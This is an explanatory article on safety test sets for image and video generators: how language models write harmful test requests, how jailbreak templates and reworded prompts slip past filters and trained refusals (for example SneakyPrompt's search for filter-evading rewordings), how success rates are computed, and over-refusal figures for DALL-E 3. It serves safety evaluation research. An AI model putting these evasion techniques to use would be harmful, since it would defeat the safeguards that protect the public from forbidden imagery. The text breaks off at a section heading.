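# Harmful test prompts written by language models and wrapped in jailbreak templates, for image, video and other multimodal generators

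## What the test sets contain and what they test

A test set for an image or video generator is a fixed collection of requests for things the generator should not produce, such as sexual images of real people, graphic violence, extremist propaganda, and diagrams for making weapons. Developers run these sets on a model before release, and outside researchers run them afterwards. They submit each request and count how often the result is harmful. A set may hold several thousand requests, which are slow to write by hand, so testers now have language models write many of them. Testers submit some requests in plain words, wrap others in text that makes a model less likely to refuse, or reword them so that a filter misses them.

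The result is usually a percentage. Its usefulness depends on how the testers made the requests and what readers can infer from it about a system that the public uses.

### Kinds of generator

"Generator" here means any model that produces images, video, audio or text from a request, which may combine text and images. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) sorts generators by their type of output. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney are mostly diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by an encoded version of the request, until a picture remains. Text-to-video models add a component that handles how the scene changes from frame to frame.

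Some video generators take a start image as well as text, and whether a request is harmful then depends on the two together. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), a test set for such models, includes a start image of hands beside a knife. The image yields a cooking video when paired with a sentence about chopping vegetables and a scene of self-harm when paired with a different sentence, so a filter that checks only the image cannot tell the two requests apart.

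Models that take images as input and produce text have an image encoder, a language model, and a component that translates between them. Their harmful output is text, and the image is part of the prompt.

Chat models that draw come in two designs. In one, a language model handles the conversation and passes a description to a separate diffusion model. In the other, a single network produces both words and pictures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) places that company's GPT-4o image generation in the single-network group: it is autoregressive, meaning that it builds its output piece by piece as a language model builds a sentence. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards.)

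Users of a chat model can upload pictures, combine them, and ask for changes over several turns, so a test set of text prompts alone misses some of the ways to get a forbidden image. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turned each of 781 descriptions of forbidden pictures into four requests: one in text alone, one to edit an image, one to combine two images, and one spread over a series of edits. GPT-5 produced harmful images for 26.4% of the text requests and 34.8% of the combinations. Gemini 2.5 produced them most often for the series of edits, at 53.9% against 44.0% for text, while combining images made almost no difference.

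### The layers of a deployed system

A deployed system is a generator as the public uses it, with its filters, chat model, account rules and updates. OpenAI lists the safeguards around GPT-4o's image generation in the order they apply. When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture, the chat model reads the request first and can reply with a refusal instead of calling the image tool. If it calls the tool, an input filter checks the text and any uploaded images. The filter consists of classifiers, which are models that sort material into categories such as "violent" or "permitted", and it blocks the request if they flag a violation.

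If a request gets through to the generator, the generator's training affects what it draws. Black Forest Labs (2026), the company behind the FLUX image models, describes rounds of extra training that suppress certain concepts, making a prompt for abusive sexual imagery less likely to produce it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the version of that generator that reasons before drawing was trained to turn a forbidden request into a safe one and draw that instead.

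The output filter comes last and examines the finished picture before the user sees it. For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes automated checks on the frames, a transcript of the audio, and a written description of the scene.

The trained behaviour is the only one of these layers that belongs to the generator itself. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, a guide to Gemini's text models, likewise states that filters act as a barrier but "don't directly influence the model's behavior". An outside tester often has to guess which layer stopped a request, though the form of the failure sometimes shows which one it was. With Google's video generator, according to Google Cloud, an error message points to the input filter, and fewer videos than the user asked for point to the output filter. Lee and colleagues separate system-level refusals, which return an error or nothing,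 from model-level refusals, in which the model writes that it declines. For image requests, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 gave only system-level refusals.

Many researchers test only a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, rather than a deployed system. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own machine. Black Forest Labs' open-weight image model *FLUX.2 dev* comes with filters in the same repository, and its licence requires users to run filters or review the material by hand. A tester who loads only the weights measures the model's trained behaviour without the filters. This is useful because a malicious user can leave the filters out too, but it does not measure how often a hosted service shows people harmful images.

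A model can produce far more forbidden images than its filters let through. OpenAI ran ChatGPT Images 2.0, in its standard mode, on prompts that its staff had designed to produce forbidden pictures. Of 3,112 images, 685 (22.0%) violated the company's policy. The prompt and image filters together missed 27 of those, or 0.9% of all the images. OpenAI was testing its own product, but few outsiders could run this test, because it requires seeing the images that the filters would have blocked. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for text models. It found that nearly every jailbreak technique it tested could be detected by at least one safety filter, and concluded that earlier studies may have overstated the practical success of such attacks. That caution is warranted, because the filter a given company runs might not block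 an attack that some filter in the study detected.

One generator can also sit inside several systems. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) sent harmful prompts to OpenAI's DALL-E 3 through the programming interface that developers use and through the ChatGPT website. The interface gave a safe response to 67.4% of them and the website to 82.5%, though the website was tested on only about half as many prompts. The website also refused far more harmless prompts that merely sounded risky (51.7% against 18.5%). Refusing a request that the developer's own policy allows is called over-refusal. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the website's filter settings are stricter, but they could not check. Settings also vary between customers. Google Cloud lets users of its Imagen image generator choose how aggressively it filters, according to its *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*.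 A test result therefore applies only to the product and configuration tested, as they were on the date of the test.

### One request from category to verdict

As a harmless example of how a test request comes about, suppose that a developer's policy forbids drawing a certain company's logo. Real policies do cover such things, and researchers have used even milder stand-ins. *Modal Aphasia* (2025), a study of models that handle both text and images, trained image generators to refuse requests for pictures of feet.

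The testers begin with a list of risk categories, and the logo falls under intellectual property. A language model, called the prompt writer, then writes concrete test requests. Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for this. They first collected twenty "unsafe triggers" for each subcategory. A trigger is the smallest concrete element that makes a request forbidden, which here would be the logo. The model then generated an ordinary setting in which the trigger could naturally appear, such as a paper cup on a café table, and finally wrote a request for each kind of task. For a text-to-image model, the request would be for a paper cup with the company's logo on it.

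That sentence is the base request, a harmful request in plain words before any wrapping or alteration. The prompt writer's choices already affect the result at this stage. Lee and colleagues deliberately added the everyday setting because simple filters catch blunt requests, and testers then learn little about the generator.

The testers may then place a jailbreak template around the base request. A template is reusable text meant to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, for instance by assigning it a fictional role. Any template can be combined with any request, so a hundred base requests and twenty templates give two thousand prompts without further writing. A template may change the answer of a chat model, which follows instructions, but for a diffusion model with no chat model in front of it, the template is mostly extra text to illustrate.

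An altered prompt works differently. A person or a program rewords the base request itself so that a filter misses it; the company's name might give way to a description. Liu and colleagues express the aim as an optimisation problem. For a generator M, find prompts x that make

S_harm(M(x)) as large as possible, while S_tox(x) < ε

where S_harm scores how harmful the output is, S_tox scores how harmful the prompt looks, and ε is the threshold below which the prompt escapes the filter. A good altered prompt looks innocent and still produces the forbidden picture.

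Rewording a prompt can defeat trained refusals as well as filters. The models in *Modal Aphasia* refused most prompts that contained the word "feet". When the prompt used the rare expression "secondary balance units" instead, only one of the models ever refused. A developer who did not know the expression would have had no reason to test it. A fixed test set has the same limit, because it covers only the wordings its makers thought of.

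The system now blocks the request or returns a picture, and a judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another model, assesses the result. In the logo example, the judge has to decide whether the mark on the cup is the company's logo, which is easy for a clean copy and harder for a smudge in the right colours. Cheng and colleagues used a majority vote of three models that read images, and gave them the prompt along with the picture, because an image that violates someone's privacy can look ordinary without it. Lee and colleagues also used three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the prompts. Their panel's ratings correlated closely with those of three human annotators (r = 0.962) on a sample of responses. Such checks matter because judges make mistakes, and testers can use the human labels to calibrate a judge, which means setting the threshold at which it counts an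 output as harmful.

### The success rate

The usual summary of all the verdicts is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = outputs judged harmful / requests run

Suppose the testers run ten versions of the logo request. The system blocks four. Three return a cup with a blank side or an invented mark, and three return a cup with the forbidden logo. The attack success rate is 3/10, or 30%. (Dividing by the six pictures that came back would give 50%, so the denominator needs stating.)

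Seven requests failed to produce the logo. Filters blocked four of them, and in the other three cases the generator ran and drew something harmless. The formula counts all seven alike, but a change to the system would affect the two groups differently. If someone removed the filters or found wordings that got past them, the four blocked requests might all produce logos, and the rate could rise to 70%. A new version of the generator could change the three harmless pictures even if the filters stayed the same.

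Image generators differ considerably in how often they refuse harmful prompts, answer them with harmless images, or produce harmful ones. In the test by Cheng and colleagues, DALL-E 3's programming interface refused 57.2% of harmful prompts and answered about another 10% with harmless images, which leaves roughly a third that produced harmful ones. By contrast, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which used a different set of prompts, reports 77.0% harmless images, 21.9% blocked, and 1.09% harmful images that would have reached the user for the main model it covers. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* says that Google's Nano Banana Pro tends to change a risky prompt and draw a safer picture, while Seedream 4.5 either blocks the request or lets a highly toxic image through.

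A harmless output can also mean that the model was too weak to do what the prompt asked. Show-o, a small open model in the *UniSAFE* tests, had a success rate of 0.0% on requests that pair an image with a text answer. Lee and colleagues rated refusals 0 and harmless answers 1, and Show-o's average rating was 1.00, so it refused practically nothing. Its successor, Show-o2, reached 13.2% on the same requests, and on text-only requests the rate rose from 15.5% to 54.1%. Lee and colleagues suspect that part of the increase came from the new version's different underlying language model.

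## How language models came to write test requests: the 2022 DeepMind study and the first image sets

In 2022 Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had one language model write questions for another and counted how often the answers were offensive. Until then people had written most such tests, by hand or by filling in templates. The paper, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, argued that the expense of hand-writing limited how many failures testers could find. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before its enemies do. The study tested a text chatbot, but within about a year other researchers were using language models to write requests for pictures.

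### Four ways to write a question

The experiment used Gopher, a DeepMind language model, in three roles. The chatbot under test was the full 280-billion-parameter model, with a hand-written prompt that set it up for conversation. A second copy of the full model wrote the questions. A much smaller version estimated the probability r that each reply was offensive. Perez and colleagues had trained it on an existing collection of conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots.

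They tried four ways of producing questions.

The simplest method in the 2022 DeepMind study gave the language model no example questions. The researchers gave Gopher the heading "List of questions to ask someone", followed by the number 1, and let it continue the list. They kept every new line that contained a question mark until they had half a million different questions. The heading didn't ask for provocative questions, but 18,444 of the questions (3.7%) drew an offensive reply from the chatbot being tested.

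In the second method, Perez and colleagues gave Gopher five of those earlier questions before it wrote a new one. They picked the five at random but favoured questions that had worked, weighting each by e^(r/T), where r was the score of its reply and T was 0.1. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one whose reply scored 0.1.

The third method was supervised training. The researchers trained Gopher further on 90% of the successful questions, going through them only once so that it would not just memorise them.

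The fourth was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Here the reward was −log(1 − r), which climbs steeply as r approaches 1. This kind of training can collapse onto a single winning question, so Perez and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the model that the supervised method had produced:

loss = α × drift + (1 − α) × reinforcement-learning loss

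A smaller α means a weaker penalty and more pressure to succeed.

To compare the methods, they took 2,598 questions from each, matching the number of opening questions in the human collection. They measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which scores how closely a question's wording matches that of the most similar question among 1,000 others. A higher score means more repetition.

| How the questions were written | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences | Questions that were themselves offensive |
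|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% | 2.3% |
| Sampled examples | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Supervised training | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| Paid people | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% | 35.6% |

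Offensive replies and repetition both increase down the first six rows. Between α = 0.4 and α = 0.3, the share of offensive replies tripled, while the share of distinct three-word sequences fell by more than half. At the strongest setting, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it often drew an offensive reply, so the model produced many versions of that question. The 42.3% rate therefore largely reflects repeated tests of one weakness. A developer could lower it considerably by fixing the chatbot's answers about invisibility, without fixing its other faults.

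The success rate can rise without much loss of diversity. When Perez and colleagues repeated the first two methods with a 7-billion-parameter Gopher as the writer, favouring successful examples more heavily raised the success rate from 4.3% to 13.4%, while Self-BLEU hardly changed (32.5 to 33.7). However, the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 4.8% to 36.1%, about the same as among questions written by paid people. This makes little difference when testing a chatbot with no input filter, but a filter would probably catch many such blunt requests.

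Questions generated by reinforcement learning at α = 0.4 did about as well as the human-written ones on both success and variety. The two sets of questions exposed partly different faults. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human collection.

The more useful finding for later builders was probably that the model writing the questions was easy to redirect. Perez and colleagues changed the heading to ask for questions about a person's phone number and got 100,000 new questions, and 3,206 of the replies contained a phone number. They usually found a heading for a new kind of harm in a few minutes.

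Perez and colleagues cautioned that if no question draws a harmful reply, this is evidence of low risk only for the kinds of questions asked, and a language model writes more readily about some topics and groups than others. The judge can also miss some kinds of harmful reply. In DeepMind's announcement of 7 February 2022, they described the method as one component alongside many others.

### I2P: prompts that people had already used

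Tests written for language models worked badly on image generators. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) first tried an existing set of toxic sentence openings on Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and many of the pictures showed little but jumbled letters. The sentences did not describe anything to draw, so the team switched to image requests written by people.

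*Safe Latent Diffusion* introduced a test set called I2P, for "inappropriate image prompts". Its 4,703 prompts came from Lexica, a website that stores images made with Stable Diffusion together with the prompts that produced them. The researchers searched Lexica for 26 terms covering seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They collected the prompts behind the top 250 images for each term, then removed duplicates. Ordinary users had written these prompts for their own purposes, without instructions from the researchers. Classifiers rather than human reviewers scored the images. I2P was used to measure how often a generator produces inappropriate images, and how much that rate falls with a method such as the paper's own, which steers the generator away from such content while it makes the image.

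A text classifier marked only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. Yet when Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images from each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, their two image classifiers flagged 39% of the results. The share ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. Some of these flags are errors, since they describe one of the classifiers as conservative and put the rate of false alarms at roughly 9%. Even so, a tester who invents requests by thinking of harmful words would miss most of the harmless-looking prompts that produce harmful pictures.

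The collection method also pushed the figure up. Lexica's search compares the search term with the picture, not with the text of the prompt, so a prompt entered I2P because Stable Diffusion had already produced an image from it that was close to a term such as "violence" or "nudity". Running the prompts through Stable Diffusion again was bound to give a high rate, and a different generator could score lower without being any better protected.

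I2P was still in use three years after its release. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025), a study of how to remove unsafe content from models that link images and text, used it as one of two safety tests.

Other early image sets came from people too, or from simple substitution. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists 500 sentences from the message board 4chan, 404 prompts from Lexica, and 30 that researchers made by dropping phrases into one fixed sentence. ("NSFW", "not safe for work", is the field's usual label for sexual, violent and otherwise offensive material.)

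### NSFW-200: a small set written with ChatGPT

In *SneakyPrompt*, Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) tested safety filters with a program that took a blocked request and searched for a rewording that the filter missed. They had ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, write 200 starting requests using a method from a Reddit post. The set, known as NSFW-200, covers sexual and bloody scenes.

*SneakyPrompt* counts a reworded prompt as an attack only if the filter would have blocked the original, so every prompt in NSFW-200 has to be explicit enough to be blocked. Prompts in I2P, by contrast, tend to be mildly worded but still produce harmful pictures. A success rate on NSFW-200 therefore measures how well a filter withstands deliberate attempts to evade it, and is little guide to what happens when ordinary users type ordinary sentences. With 200 prompts, the set is small enough for one person to read in full,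 unlike the sets that followed.

Later users of these prompts do not always keep track of where they came from. *AEIOU* (2024), a paper on filtering prompts, describes both I2P and NSFW-200 as "manually collected prompts with explicit harmful semantics". The description fits neither set well, because ChatGPT wrote NSFW-200 and most I2P prompts are not explicit.

### CoPro: captions written around a list of concepts

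CoPro, short for "Concepts and Prompts", is much larger. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) created it in *Latent Guard* to train a filter that checks whether a request contains any idea on a list of forbidden concepts, even if it is worded differently. The training needed thousands of requests, each tied to a known concept, and no such collection existed.

They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight language model from the French company Mistral, do nearly all the writing. First it expanded a few sample terms per category into a list of 723 harmful concepts. Then it wrote image captions for each concept, ten at a time. The instructions required each caption to be at most 20 words long, describe a visible scene and contain the exact concept word, and they included sample captions to imitate and one to avoid. Next, the model rewrote each harmful caption as a harmless one on the same subject, so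 that the filter would learn to react to the harmful element and not to its surroundings. Two more versions replaced the concept word, one with a synonym and the other with a string of text that a program had optimised to mean the same thing to the image generator. No stage of the pipeline involves a person reading the captions.

The parts that Liu, Khakzar and colleagues list add up to 56,526 harmful captions, exactly a quarter of the published total of 226,104 prompts. The total therefore seems to count each caption once per version, which overstates how many different requests the model wrote. The set is still large, with about 78 separate captions per concept.

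The instructions required every caption to contain the exact concept word, which made a plain list of forbidden words look sufficient on the basic version of the test. On concepts held back from training, the word list sorted 89.5% of captions correctly, compared with 86.7% for the new filter. When synonyms replaced the concept words, the word list dropped to 48.2%, no better than guessing, while the filter stayed at 82.4%.

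Explicit words did not make the pictures more harmful, either. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the same pair of image classifiers that Schramowski and colleagues had used, 23.2% of CoPro's plainly worded harmful captions led to a flagged image, compared with 36.5% of I2P's prompts. Part of the difference must come from I2P's selection of prompts by their pictures, but the comparison still counts against the assumption that a request which reads as harmful will produce a harmful image. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) criticizes both sets for labeling prompts by text alone, since the same prompt can produce a safe image from one model and an unsafe one from another. This is somewhat unfair to I2P, which includes an estimate of how often each prompt produces an inappropriate image. The paper's own set copies CoPro's first two stages, keeps every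 concept the model proposes "without manual filtering", and then labels the images.

### What a model writer adds and what it leaves out

Language models can write many more test requests than people can. Perez and colleagues compared half a million opening questions from Gopher with 2,598 written by people. *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web* (2025) describes a "million scale" dataset whose harmful image descriptions came from a Mistral model. A dataset builder can also ask a model for categories of request that users seldom type, which searching Lexica would not supply.

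Coverage matters because the public sets cover harms unevenly. Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*, classified 119,561 prompts from eight datasets under one scheme of harms. About 49% concerned sexual content, and no other harmful category passed 8%. More than 98% of the prompts were in English. CoPro was among the three best-balanced sets, and the 200 prompts from *SneakyPrompt* were among the three least balanced. A language model wrote both, so the difference comes from what the builders asked for.

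The same review suggests that model-written prompts can vary widely in meaning. To measure this variety, Bavalatti and colleagues turned each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averaged the distance between pairs, where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated. CoPro scored 0.91, the highest of the eight sets, compared with 0.80 for I2P and 0.69 for the *SneakyPrompt* set. Some of CoPro's lead probably comes from its harmless rewrites, since harmless prompts in general scored highest of all, but most of it is what one would expect from a set that had to cover 723 concepts. Mixtral was given a new subject every ten captions and had no reward for success, which had led Gopher to settle on invisibility.

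A concept list does not vary the style, though. Every CoPro caption is a single grammatical sentence of at most 20 words about a visible scene. I2P prompts are not longer on average, but people typed them to get a particular picture. The *Latent Guard* experiments suggest how much this matters. The filter ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 98.5% of the time on CoPro's basic test, but 74.9% of the time on I2P mixed with harmless captions, where guessing would give 50%. The drop cannot be attributed entirely to who wrote the prompts, because many I2P prompts contain nothing objectionable, which makes them hard for any filter that reads only text. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues themselves warn that text from a language model may differ from what a deployed system receives, and advise adding data that resembles real use.

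Model-written text can also contain unintended faults. The largest set in the review consists of about 56,000 captions that image-captioning models wrote for explicit pictures. The meaningless string "araffe", which Bavalatti and colleagues trace to the captioning models, appears nearly 3,000 times. No user would type it, and a filter trained on the set could learn to treat it as a sign of sexual content. A person reading a few hundred of the captions would probably have noticed the string.

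### Writers that refuse

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports that most language models decline to write harmful image descriptions when asked directly, so people building test sets choose models that refuse less. Perez and colleagues hardly faced this problem, because Gopher had not been trained to refuse and the basic heading they prompted it with asked for nothing harmful. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues later chose Mixtral for CoPro because, they explain, it could produce the required data when instructed.

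This choice affects how well the test set covers each kind of harm, whatever the set's size, because models refuse some topics more than others. When Bavalatti and colleagues asked GPT-4o only to attach topic tags to existing prompts, it often declined, most noticeably for prompts about harm to children and about violence and extremism. A model with similar limits would write few prompts in some of the most serious categories, and a generator could then look safe in those categories because it had barely been tested there. A builder can check for this by counting how many requests the model refused in each category, and publishing the counts would let readers check too.

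The choice of a permissive language model also affects what the harmful requests look like. A model that will write anything does not necessarily write the most realistic or inventive requests, and if several builders use the same few permissive models, their test sets may share the same gaps. Borrowing vocabulary can have a similar effect. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* took the harmful keywords for its own test from ViSU, an earlier dataset, and *SafeR-CLIP* uses ViSU itself as its second safety test, beside I2P. A generator that does well on both the first paper's test and ViSU has therefore been tested on some of the same words twice.

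Later test builders have used GPT-4 to write requests for video generators. They have also used language models that learn from feedback as they write requests, as Gopher did in the DeepMind study's fourth method.

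## A test set for video generators built from three sources: T2VSafetyBench

In *T2VSafetyBench* (NeurIPS 2024), Miao, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmful requests for video generators. They combined these with requests from real users and altered prompts from automated attacks to make a test set of 5,151 prompts in 14 categories. An earlier version of the paper, posted the same year, had 4,400 prompts in 12 categories, and its main table covered four generators. Later papers refer to both versions. *SafeGen-Bench* describes a framework of 12 categories, while Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a defence on all 14 in *TrajShield*.

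### Where the prompts came from

| Source | Prompts | What the researchers took from it |
|---|---|---|
| VidProM | 1,787 | Requests that users typed for video generators |
| I2P | 87 | Requests that users typed for an image generator |
| UnsafeBench | 665 | Unsafe images, for which the researchers wrote requests by hand |
| Gate2AI | 302 | Requests that users shared on a prompt website |
| GPT-4 | 1,558 | Requests from the model, after screening by hand |
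| Automated attacks | 752 | Altered prompts |

The first four rows add up to 2,841 prompts, or 55% of the set, and Miao and colleagues call them real-world data. The label doesn't quite fit the 665 prompts from UnsafeBench, a collection of about 10,000 images, because no user typed those prompts. VidProM, which supplied about a third of the whole set, is the only one of the four sources made up of requests for videos.

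VidProM contains 1.67 million different prompts. Miao and colleagues looked for harmful ones by keeping those that scored above 0.8 on Detoxify, a classifier for toxic text, and then selecting from them by hand. This favours prompts that sound harmful. The same cut-off would probably have discarded nearly all of I2P, because most of its prompts are mildly worded.

An input filter can easily stop bluntly worded requests before any video is generated. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a test from VidProM, other prompt collections and the T2VSafetyBench categories, and used a model that reads both text and video to check each prompt in advance. The model blocked 366 of 374 unsafe prompts and none of 225 harmless ones. It blocked only 21.8% of another 509 requests, which had a harmful purpose but did not name the harm. Only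 21.2% of those 509 requests led to harmful video, so vague wording also makes attacks less effective. A generator with a decent input filter could therefore do well on the VidProM share of T2VSafetyBench and still let through more mildly worded requests.

### How GPT-4 wrote its share

Miao and colleagues took their categories from the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and from a survey of dozens of AI safety practitioners. For each category, they gave GPT-4 the purpose of the test, a definition of about one sentence and some examples, and asked it for varied requests of different lengths and complexity. Violence, for instance, is defined as physical aggression, harm or brutality, including self-harm and cruelty to animals, while gore is a separate category for excessive blood and severe injuries.

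GPT-4 still repeated itself, because a language model that has written a sentence becomes more likely to write it again, even when told to vary what it writes. The researchers went through the output and deleted prompts that meant much the same as an existing one. A measure that compares wording, such as the Self-BLEU score in the DeepMind study, could miss two requests that describe the same scene in different words.

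Deleting near-duplicates adds no new subjects, so Miao and colleagues also used Self-Instruct, a procedure in which a language model writes new examples based on a pool of existing ones. The pool combined the prompts from VidProM, I2P, UnsafeBench and Gate2AI with those GPT-4 had already written, and GPT-4 used it as a guide to write a wider range of requests. Unlike the DeepMind team, Miao and colleagues do not describe favouring examples that had worked, so apparently nothing steered GPT-4 towards the generators' weak points.

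The sources are less separate than they appear in the table because of the seeds. Some of GPT-4's prompts imitate those of real users or GPT-4's own earlier output. Subjects that were rare in the pool probably stayed rare in the new prompts.

In a final round, the researchers reread the prompts and edited them to fit the category definitions, which left 1,558. These prompts received much more human attention than CoPro's captions did.

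The other 752 are altered prompts, which three published attack methods produced automatically.

### Nine generators, scored by GPT-4o and by people

Miao and colleagues did not run the full set because of computing costs and because some services block such requests. They used a subset of 689 prompts and made one video per prompt with each of nine generators. They gave GPT-4o one frame per second of video, the prompt and the category's definition, and it scored each video's unsafety from 0% to 100%, with anything above 50% counted as unsafe. Sixty volunteers watched the complete videos, and at least three rated each one. Blocked requests evidently counted as safe, since two models whose filters stopped nearly all the sexual requests scored 0.0% in that category.

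The table shows the share of unsafe videos. The last column averages the human raters' figures for three categories where the harm comes from the sequence of frames.

| Generator | All categories, GPT-4o | All categories, people | Copyright, GPT-4o | Copyright, people | Sequence categories, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora-Plan 1.2.0 | 22.3% | 18.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| Kling | 30.0% | 27.2% | 85.7% | 38.1% | 28.0% |
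| Luma | 33.8% | 39.1% | 85.7% | 81.0% | 31.9% |
| Vidu | 36.2% | 35.2% | 71.4% | 23.8% | 47.1% |
| Gen-3 | 36.4% | 37.9% | 61.9% | 57.1% | 32.7% |
| Ying | 40.8% | 41.3% | 66.7% | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 47.5% | 50.5% | 76.2% | 95.2% | 41.7% |
| Pika 1.5 | 48.6% | 51.2% | 14.3% | 9.5% | 45.1% |
| Open-Sora 1.1 | 58.0% | 61.9% | 33.3% | 38.1% | 65.9% |

Open-Sora-Plan and Open-Sora, at opposite ends of the table, are separate projects despite their similar names. Both are open alternatives to OpenAI's Sora, which the researchers could not test.

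GPT-4o and the volunteers ranked the models in nearly the same order, though Luma moves from third-lowest to fifth-lowest when people do the rating. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.775, on a scale where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step. Miao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is a reasonable judge for large tests, and it probably is for a rough ranking of models. But correlation doesn't measure how often the judges agree on individual videos, and it can be high even when one judge consistently counts more videos as unsafe.

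### Twenty-one copyright prompts

In the copyright category, GPT-4o rated 85.7% of Kling's videos unsafe, and people rated 38.1% unsafe. Every percentage in the paper's copyright row corresponds to a whole number of videos out of 21, so the category had 21 prompts. GPT-4o therefore flagged 18 of Kling's videos and people flagged 8. The same arithmetic gives 27 prompts about public figures and 35 about one thing changing into another. The largest category, pornography, had 85.

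With 21 prompts, one video changes the rate by almost five percentage points, so any confidence interval (the range in which the true rate plausibly lies) would be wide. The average still gives each category the same weight, so copyright accounts for about 3% of the prompts but 7% of the average. If GPT-4o's ratings of Kling's logos had matched the volunteers' ratings, Kling's overall rate would have been 26.6% instead of 30.0%.

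GPT-4o's errors also went in both directions. It rated Kling and Luma equal on copyright, while people found more than twice as many infringing videos from Luma. For Stable Video Diffusion, it counted 16 videos and people counted 20. A simple correction for an overly strict judge would therefore make some results worse, and calibration would need human labels for each generator. One possible cause is that GPT-4o saw the prompt. A brand name in the text may have made it more likely to see a logo in a vague mark, although it was told to judge only the frames.

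The human ratings also changed sharply between versions of the paper. In the earlier version, GPT-4 and the human raters both gave Kling a rate above 84% for copyright and 0.0% for public figures. In the later version, the rate for public figures was 44.4% according to GPT-4o and 48.1% according to people. The rate for disturbing content fell from above 70% to 26.7%. The prompts had changed between versions, and the service's filters may have changed as well, so a category result for one model is hard to interpret without the prompts.

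Open-Sora-Plan has the lowest average rate, but it was apparently tested on fewer prompts than the other models, so comparing its average with theirs requires particular care. In most categories, its percentages are consistent with a smaller number of prompts, for instance 66 instead of 85 for pornography and 39 instead of 50 for discrimination.

### Harm that appears only across frames

Three of the 14 categories are specific to video. In "sequential action", each still looks harmless but the action as a whole does not. In "dynamic variation", something harmless turns into something unsafe. "Coherent contextual" risk arises when separate elements combine into a message, such as a billboard showing a swear word in two halves.

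Zou and colleagues write the difference from ordinary image harm as two formulas. For a video V with frames v₁ to v_T, they are

static risk = the maximum of S_static(v_t) over all single frames t

dynamic risk = the maximum of S_dynamic(v_t₁ … v_t₂) over all stretches with t₁ ≤ t₂

where each S is 1 for unsafe material and 0 otherwise. A filter that inspects one frame at a time can compute only the static risk. As Cao and colleagues point out, a checker that pools its frame scores without regard to order gives a harmful clip and a shuffled copy of it the same result.

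GPT-4o received only a few frames of each video, all at once. In the earlier version of the test, Pika's videos lasted three seconds at 24 frames per second, so sampling one frame per second left about three of 72 frames. Miao and colleagues consider this enough because the generators of the time produced only gradual changes, and they cite the correlation with human ratings as support. But the three categories that depend on the order of frames are among the five with the lowest correlations out of 14, and coherent contextual risk has the lowest of all, at 0.627.

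In that category, GPT-4o flagged more videos than people did for all nine generators, on average 41% compared with 27%. Harm missed between the sampled frames evidently doesn't fully explain why its judgments differed from people's. Miao and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o has trouble understanding how elements combine over time. It may also have relied on the prompt, which describes the complete message even when the video fails to show it.

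Results from Cao and colleagues suggest that reading frames as a sequence helps more than sampling them more densely. They used a generator that streams each piece of video to viewers as soon as it is ready, and counted the harmful frames that got through. Without a defence, an average of 46.25 harmful frames out of 81 got through. An image checker let through 14.20 at one frame per second and 9.36 at 16 frames per second. A model that read each piece as a short clip let through 0.91, but some of that advantage is circular, because the same model helped decide which frames counted as harmful. Cao and colleagues also tested a guard that used less computation by calling on the clip-reading model only when needed. It let through 0.32 frames of pornography and 3.89 of harmful sequential action, the hardest category.

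Zou and colleagues use "temporal" in a second sense, for prompts that look harmless but lead to harmful videos because the generator has to invent what happens next. For example, a request for a heated argument may become a video of a fight. The last frames could be unsafe on their own, so an ordinary image checker might catch them, but a prompt filter would have had nothing to flag. T2VSafetyBench's definition is nearly the reverse, because it covers videos whose single frames look innocent and whose prompts may state the harmful idea openly.

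### Weak models that look safe

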